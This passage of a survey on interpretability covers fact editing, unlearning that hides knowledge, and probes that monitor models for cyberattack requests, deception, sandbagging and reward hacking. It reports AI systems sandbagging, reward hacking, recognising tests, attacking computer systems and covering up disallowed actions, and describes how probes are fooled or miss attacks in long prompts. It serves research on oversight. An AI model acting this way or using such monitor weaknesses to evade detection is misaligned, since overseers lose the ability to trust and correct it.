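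Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and found parts that match much of the known circuit for the name task. In one of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, deleting a single pair of query and key parts from the weights largely removed that attention pattern. Some parts were less specific than the task seems to require, such as one that represents "token following a name" instead of "token after John".

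ASPD's advantage on the odd-one-out test comes partly from its design, because its parts switch on and off with features that a sparse autoencoder has already made easy to recognise. Cao and colleagues left out VPD's ablation training, which had mixed or negative effects on their scores. ASPD therefore gives readable parts in a model with eight billion parameters, but it is not trained to preserve the model's output under arbitrary combinations of ablations, the test that the six-part circuit for "her" failed.

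## Editing a behaviour where it was located

When Cao and colleagues deleted one pair of parts from GPT-2 small's weights, an attention pattern largely disappeared. This is the result one hopes for from an edit, meaning a change to a model that removes or alters one particular behaviour. Whether other edits go as well should depend on how the behaviour runs through the network:

| How the behaviour runs | The behaviour after removal | Other abilities |
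|---|---|---|
| Through a few parts of its own | ends | almost unharmed |
| Through a few shared parts | ends | suffer |
| Through parts with backups | survives or returns | almost unharmed |
| Through thousands of small contributions | fades as the edit grows | suffer if the parts are shared |

These predictions apply to edits that remove parts of the model. Many edits instead write something new into the weights, and a strong new signal can outweigh an old one that is still there. An edit can therefore succeed even if the behaviour never ran through the parts it changed.

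### Rewriting one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the prompt instead of using a second prompt. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", which usually stopped the model from predicting "Seattle". They then restored activations from the normal run one at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" each one recovered.

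Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from MLP layers. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

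They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single matrix in one MLP layer. ROME treats the layer's output matrix $W$ as a memory. The neurons' activations at the end of "Space Needle" are a key $k$, and $Wk$ is the value that the layer retrieves for it. ROME searches for a value $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

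where $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v$. Any other key $k'$ receives a fraction $k^{\top}C^{-1}k' / k^{\top}C^{-1}k$ of the same change. If $C$ is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, a landmark whose key has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the Space Needle's gets a tenth of the change. The edit is therefore only as specific as the keys are distinct.

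Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts, one at a time. They counted how often the new answer became more likely than the true one, both for the original wording and for paraphrases. They also counted how often the true answer remained more likely for neighbouring subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer, same wording | New answer, paraphrases | True answer, neighbours |
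|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Same, with small weight changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

ROME did well on all three measures, roughly as expected if each fact had its own location in the model. But while the new answer's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points in the original wording, the gap was only 62.7 in paraphrases. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". The model also generates details that the edit doesn't support. After an edit that moved Pierre Curie from physics to medicine, it wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

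### Tracing does not show where to edit

Meng and colleagues thought ROME's success confirmed their tracing results because, on average, edits worked best in the same middle layers where tracing effects were largest. But these averages could agree even if tracing effects and editing success were unrelated for individual facts, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers.

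Edits in the layers that ROME and its successor normally change worked even for the many facts that tracing placed in other layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a larger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

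These percentages make tracing look slightly worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variation was between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, even though much more variation remained to be explained. Tracing helped most in an artificial task built to resemble it, in which the edit had to restore the right answer to a noisy prompt.

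Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose layers 10 to 14 together raise the logit of "Seattle" by 5. An edit to layer 6 that raises the logit of "Paris" by 12 would change the answer even if layers 10 to 14 contributed as before. On this account, many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured something similar about the middle layers, so the two papers disagree more about what a successful edit proves than about how models store facts.

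Tracing measures where information is present during a run, which can differ from where a change would alter the output. This weakens a common argument for circuits, in which researchers find a component, change it and treat the changed behaviour as confirmation. They also need to show that the same change fails elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts, two fairly small models and whole layers, so locating a behaviour more precisely than by layer might still help with editing.

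Later work gives some support to that possibility. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, report that using features to choose weight changes removes concepts more precisely and reliably. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don’t Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that erased knowledge often returns partly because editors overlook the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. If so, location matters more for deleting knowledge than for overriding it. But when one project listed by MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, used several SAE features at once to unlearn several topics, the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

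### Removing gender from a classifier

The best evidence that removing located features can work comes from a case with a clear right answer. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that relied only on gender would match gender in 100% of these cases and profession in 50%.

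The circuit found for the classifier had 67 SAE features. The researchers read examples of text that activated each feature, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task, such as those that promote words associated with women, and set these to zero. The last column of the table gives the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
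|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, after further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender, and the classifier became better at its intended task. The reliance did not return during the further training, even though gender still predicted every answer in the original one-sided data used for it. Removing neurons worked much less well, even though Marks and colleagues chose them using labels from the balanced set. These "neurons" were again coordinates of activation vectors, so the comparison is only weak evidence about true MLP neurons.

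This edit was easier than most because it only had to stop a classifier from using gender, not remove the language model's knowledge of gender. The accuracies also cover only one task. If the 55 features help Pythia choose between "he" and "she" in ordinary text, removing them there would impair that choice in a way this test could not detect.

### Skills that share neurons

Trying to remove one skill while keeping another directly tests whether the two share parts. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried this on small networks that had learned two similar skills. Each skill was telling whether the number of 1s at nine particular positions in a string of digits was odd or even. The two skills used different positions, so the task did not require them to share neurons.

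Michaud and colleagues removed neurons from a network, starting with those that mattered least to the skill they wanted to keep, and trained it briefly after each cut. Even after the largest cut the wanted skill could recover from, they could often restore some of the unwanted skill too. The training was too short to teach either skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism behind the unwanted skill must have survived in the remaining neurons.

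The random starting weights strongly affected how entangled the skills were. In some networks, the same procedure removed the unwanted skill cleanly. Two networks can learn the same skills but differ in whether an editor can separate them, so one successful edit doesn't show that the same edit would work on a copy of the model trained from different starting weights.

Further training can also separate skills. Michaud and colleagues trained the networks on the wanted skill alone, with a penalty on the weights:

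$$R = \sum_g \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Each group $g$ holds all the weights $\theta_i$ into and out of one neuron. A penalty on the sum of squares would shrink a neuron's weights less and less strongly as they got smaller. The square root keeps the strength constant, so the weights of neurons that the wanted skill doesn't need can reach zero. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill, however many neurons they removed. Like the training in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, this method changes the network to make a behaviour easier to isolate, so it doesn't show that the skills were separate beforehand.

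Michaud and colleagues tried to keep only the neurons needed for Python code in the language model Llama-3.2-1B. They removed the neurons with the lowest attribution scores, then retrained the model on Python. Removing neurons at random worked just as well after moderate retraining, which suggests that the model has no distinct set of "Python" neurons.

That conclusion may be too strong. The attribution scores correlated only moderately with the measured effects of ablation, and a poor ranking can hide a small circuit, as it did for subject-verb agreement. Python files also contain English comments, names and numbers, so predicting them requires many behaviours. Michaud and colleagues measured these models only on Python, so the experiment shows how well a skill survives pruning but not whether other skills disappear.

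More direct evidence of sharing comes from larger models. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons most important for safety overlap significantly with those most important for helpfulness, although the two need different activation patterns. The paper offers this as an explanation for the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can come with safety training. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Deleting the neurons behind a bad habit learned in fine-tuning could therefore also damage those earlier functions.

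### Knowledge that unlearning hides

Unlearning methods train a model to lose knowledge that its developers consider dangerous. Developers usually judge the result by the model's score on questions about that knowledge, but a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that something blocks the model from using it. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to unlearn the knowledge tested by WMDP-cyber, a set of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. They concluded that most methods seem to hide the hazardous knowledge without removing it.

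凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main numbers. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on 1,987 questions. In the usual test, where a model picks a letter from A to D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. For 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

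Random guessing would rank the correct text first only a quarter of the time. Some correct answers may sound more plausible than the alternatives, so a model that had never seen the material would be a useful comparison. The gap between the two tests still shows that a model can favour the right answer even when it fails to choose the right letter.

The models' internal activity suggests two kinds of concealment. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupts the computation, much as a trigger phrase activates a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that is otherwise dormant). In others, the right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and later layers then suppress it. Both fit the idea that an edit can override information without removing it.

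The models that looked most successful on the usual test had undergone the disruptive kind of unlearning. Disruption could also lower the probability of the correct text, so the nine models that did badly on both tests may not have lost the knowledge either. Blocking dangerous answers is still useful, but developers who say that a model has forgotten something need evidence beyond blocked answers.

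Deletion is difficult partly because facts are spread over many neurons. In Shone and Dunlap's companion study of ordinary facts, the researchers had to remove between 44 and 273 neurons per fact before the model got 15 of the 18 facts wrong, according to 凤凰网. That is a tiny share of roughly 460,000 neurons, but many more than the handful in some published circuits. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. It had lost the fact but kept enough related information to choose another famous Latin American author. Some of the neurons behind a fact also have other uses, like the "John" neuron that is used for both a password cracker and a Gospel, so deleting everything that supports a dangerous fact could also remove harmless ones.

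### Checking an edit

An edit should hold when the wording changes. Fine-tuning with small weight changes failed this test, because the new answer was more probable than the true one in fewer than half of Meng and colleagues' paraphrases. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes the same weakness in unlearning. Models that appeared to have forgotten information on standard tests gave different results when the researchers changed the questions. Testers should also vary the format, since the letter test and the full-text test gave such different results for the same models.

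Tests for side effects need to cover abilities close to the edited one. Meng and colleagues found almost no difference in damage between editing methods on an older benchmark that checks unrelated facts, but they found large differences when they tested neighbouring subjects. Small edits can also weaken a model's safety training.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding a vector to their activations. No single intervention worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. Multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage, which appeared when the models had to write their own answers.

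Further training can reveal whether an edit left the underlying mechanism in place. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group. They used separate facts for the test because a model might have just relearned any fact included in the retraining. 凤凰网 reports that accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so the models must have kept most of the tested facts.

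Skills are harder to check this way than separate facts, because practice on one example of a skill can teach the rest. Michaud and colleagues' approach, which suits skills better, is to compare how quickly the edited model regains the skill with how quickly a model without it learns it. If the edited model is much faster, some of the mechanism probably survived. If it is no faster, the edit may have removed the skill, though another kind of training might still bring it back.

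## Detecting a behaviour from internal activity

Detecting a behaviour requires less than removing it. A monitor needs only an internal signature, a pattern of activity that is present when the behaviour occurs and absent when it does not. An editor has to deal with every part that can produce the behaviour, including backups that start working only after the edit. If two redundant pathways both run whenever the model gives a certain answer, and at no other time, removing one does not change the answer, but a monitor can detect the answer by watching either one.

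The signature doesn't have to cause anything to be useful for detection. In the two-neuron layer that Makelov and colleagues used to explain misleading patches, the first neuron distinguished the two prompts perfectly, but later layers didn't use its value. Editing that neuron wouldn't change the output, but a monitor could use it to tell the prompts apart.

### How a probe reads a distributed signal

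The most common monitor is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a vector $x$ of the model's activations, usually the residual stream at one layer:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Researchers collect examples with and without the behaviour, record $x$ for each, and fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, leaving the model unchanged. The probe raises an alarm when $p$ exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

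A probe takes a weighted sum of every coordinate, so it can detect a signal that no small group of neurons carries. Suppose $x$ holds the activations of 1,000 neurons, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and each neuron's average is 0.1 higher when the behaviour occurs. A single neuron detects the behaviour with an AUC of only 53%, where 50% is chance. If the probe gives all 1,000 neurons a weight of 1, the behaviour raises the average total by 100. If the neurons also vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, and the AUC is 98.7%. Deleting any 50 of the neurons lowers it only to 98.5%.

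The result depends heavily on the noise being independent across neurons. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of neurons would reduce the AUC to 75%, because shared noise doesn't average out.

A successful probe is therefore not evidence that a behaviour has a circuit. It is not even evidence that the model uses the signal the probe detects, because probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

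### Neurons as ready-made detectors

Probes need labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap tested whether a model's own neurons could detect a behaviour without training. They had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using three kinds of information: the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, an automatic description of it, and the words its output vector promotes. In open-weight models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

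Harmful text can be detected from individual neurons, and someone can find those neurons from descriptions alone. Trained classifiers may do better because part of the signal is spread out, and a classifier can combine many weak signals that no one would think to choose by hand. Their advantage could also come from training on labels that show exactly where the researchers draw the line between harmful and harmless text.

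The neurons were better at steering than at detection. Adding their output vectors to the residual stream changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A neuron can steer well but detect poorly because a steering vector only has to push in the right direction, while a detector must not fire when the behaviour is absent. The "John" neuron, which fires for both a password cracker and a Gospel, is an example.

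### Catching cyberattack requests in Gemini

Google has deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how they developed them and where simpler probes failed. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash for short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then also tested them on other inputs, including very long prompts and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

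A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. The table compares it with the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study, and with a separate copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reads and classifies each prompt.

| | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
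| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in long prompts because it averaged the attack's scores with those of far more ordinary text. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score 5, in a prompt with 899,900 tokens of harmless code that each score −1. The average is −0.999, nearly the same as the −1 for harmless code alone.

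The signature was still there in long prompts, and a different way of combining the scores could detect it. Kramár and colleagues trained another linear probe in the same way, but at test time they used the highest value of a running average over recent tokens. This probe missed only 1.73% of the attacks in long prompts. However, a long prompt gives many chances for a high score, and false alarms on ordinary long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. On harmless conversations about security, they reached 75.41%. The selected probe is a compromise that takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest.

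Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% is a problem when attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, the selected probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 78 would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model that checks uncertain cases. Passing 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model because Gemini has already computed the activations the probe uses.

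These probes detect what a user asks for, not how Gemini responds, a limit they share with the region-based detector of toxic text.

### One probe for every kind of lie

A deception monitor has to detect deception by the model itself, and examples of this are hard to collect. One method, the instruction-pair probe, presents the same statement to the model twice as if the model had written it, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The statement might be "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". Researchers train the probe to tell the two runs apart. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe has to work before it is clear whether the statement is true.

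Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUCs above 96% for this method in 2025, in settings such as concealed insider trading, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). Natarajan and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers that Gemma 2 9B had written itself.

| Training of the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Default pair of instructions | 68.9% on average |
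| Best single alternative pair, chosen on held-out examples | 72.1% on average |
| Best specialised pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 79.7% on average |
| Examples from the same dataset | at least 99.3% on nine of ten |

The specialised pairs each describe one kind of deception, such as evasion, bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best pair after testing overstates the gain, because some pairs will do well on a dataset by luck. But luck cannot explain all of the gain. Natarajan and colleagues found that the pair that did best on one half of a dataset was also the best of 16 on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated test sets for each kind of deception, so that they knew the right pair in advance. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 of 16 test sets.

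The default probe's performance varied widely around its average. Its AUC was 98.4% on a set of explicit lies but 37.4% on questions from the MASK benchmark, where the model knows the truth and has an incentive to hide it. An AUC below 50% means that honest answers usually received higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Reversing the probe's scores would have given an AUC of 62.6% on MASK, close to the best specialised probe's 69.7%, but someone monitoring a deployed model would have no way of knowing that the scores needed reversing.

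One of these prompts tells the model to act as a spokesperson for the aircraft maker Boeing and protect the company's reputation. An executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe marked its answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and what the role calls for. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies classified the same answer correctly.

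### Signatures of the staging

The probes trained and tested on the same dataset may have scored near-perfectly on staged examples by detecting something other than deception, so their scores don't prove that deception has a clear signature. If the honest and deceptive examples differ in topic or in the instructions that produced them, a probe can separate them by that difference alone, and it would then fail wherever the difference is missing. This is the main weakness of probes, and testing on more data of the same kind cannot reveal it.

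Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes, varying the instructions, statements, layers and tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the statements explained only 2.5%. A similar experiment on Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% and 4.5%. They conclude that the probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the subject of the lie. The results fit a less encouraging explanation equally well, that a probe captures whatever its instructions evoke, which may be play-acting. The default instructions tell the model to *pretend*, and the default probe often gave false alarms on fiction.

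In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team exploited this kind of confusion. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test, and a blue team had to work out which models were doing it. Deception probes were arguably the blue team's most successful method in the first phase of the final game. They gave clearly higher scores on one sandbagging model, Cedar, across many tests. But the red team had given two other models harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that it expected to set off the probes. They did, and the blue team found no way to correct for them.

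Surprisingly, the probes tended to indicate more deception in noughts and crosses when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. The score seems to have reflected something about the model's general state rather than the individual move. Such a score can give reason to suspect a model, but it doesn't help identify which of its moves to distrust.

Better examples would help, but they are hard to get. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are not enough on their own. A researcher who orders a model to lie knows how to label its answer, but a model following that order may not resemble one that lies for its own ends. When a model says something false without being told to, the researcher has to work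 out whether it was lying or mistaken.

A disposition as broad as deception may also have no single internal signature. Verb agreement always involves the number of a subject, but evading a question and forging a document may have little in common inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues compared how their 16 specialised probes scored the same answers, and the probes fell into four groups. Six, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave very similar scores, while the probe for counterfeiting resembled none of the others. This result, from one layer of one fairly small model, suggests that deception has several signatures, but fewer than there are named kinds of deception.

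Narrower misconduct may be easier to detect. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and describes probes that detect it in real time. The word "know" may overstate the finding, since the signal might track the opportunity to cheat rather than the cheating itself. Comparing it with the signal in a model that has the same opportunity but does the work honestly would help distinguish the two.

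### Looking for something unexpected

A probe can find only what its designers thought to label. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that his team at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders after spending much of 2024 on autoencoders. Linear probes and steering vectors worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Autoencoders were useful when the researchers did not know what was going on and wanted hypotheses.

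A probe uses labelled examples to search every direction in activation space for the one that best separates them. An autoencoder's directions are fixed beforehand, and it may have split the relevant concept among several features or left it in the reconstruction error. But someone can read through the autoencoder features active on a strange answer and notice one they would not have thought to look for.

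Neurons can help in the same way. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, so anything that had changed was a lead. They applied this to models with three kinds of trained behaviour:

- backdoors
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs seem unrelated to it

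The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, but it requires a copy of the model from before the training that introduced them, which outside auditors often won't have.

A newer method translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The description must contain more information about the vector for the reconstruction to be more accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that in some cases the model represented its situation as a test, although its output did not mention this.

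The training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. The two copies could learn to use descriptions that are false or misleading to a human reader, as long as the second copy can decode them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods. The descriptions can suggest what an auditor could test, but they are not reliable enough to serve as evidence alone.

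### Whether to keep looking for mechanisms

None of these tools requires a full explanation of how the model works, and their usefulness has changed the work of two leading interpretability teams. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing and steering, and designing new ones only when those fail.

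Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in tests but had often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. Subtracting this vector seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behaviour again. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test. Nanda also argues that researchers easily fool themselves unless they check their ideas against an objective task. The convincing circuits that later failed formal tests lend some support to this. He still sees a place for curiosity, but his team aims to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything useful.

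Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Its long-term aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has been difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable.

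Lindsey also argues that the work is urgent because models now do more reasoning that does not appear in their written output, where people could check it. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators need to know what drove those decisions. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

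Critics of the change worry that it favours projects that raise a score, whether or not they lead to any understanding. The essay *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this happens because work on a model's internals has drawbacks that simpler methods avoid, yet researchers judge both by the same scores. The essay also objects that nobody can trace a sentence in a natural-language description back to the part of an activation that produced it, and that the model writing the description may fabricate the thoughts it reports.

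Cammarata disputes the assumption that mechanistic work has to be so difficult. If he is right that most neurons are legible, researchers can study them directly and use AI agents to run many experiments. The explanations would still be incomplete, but they would take less work to produce.

Partial explanations could also make monitors more dependable. The unread neuron in Makelov and colleagues' example might lose its signal during a little further training, and a monitor that relied on it would stop detecting the behaviour even though it continued. Further training would be less likely to remove a signal that the behaviour depends on. Researchers can look for such signals by ablating the direction that a probe reads and checking whether the behaviour changes. This takes some mechanistic work but not a complete account of the model. To test whether the extra work makes monitors more dependable,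 they could build one monitor from a circuit and another from an ordinary probe, using the same examples, and compare them in a setting that neither was designed for.
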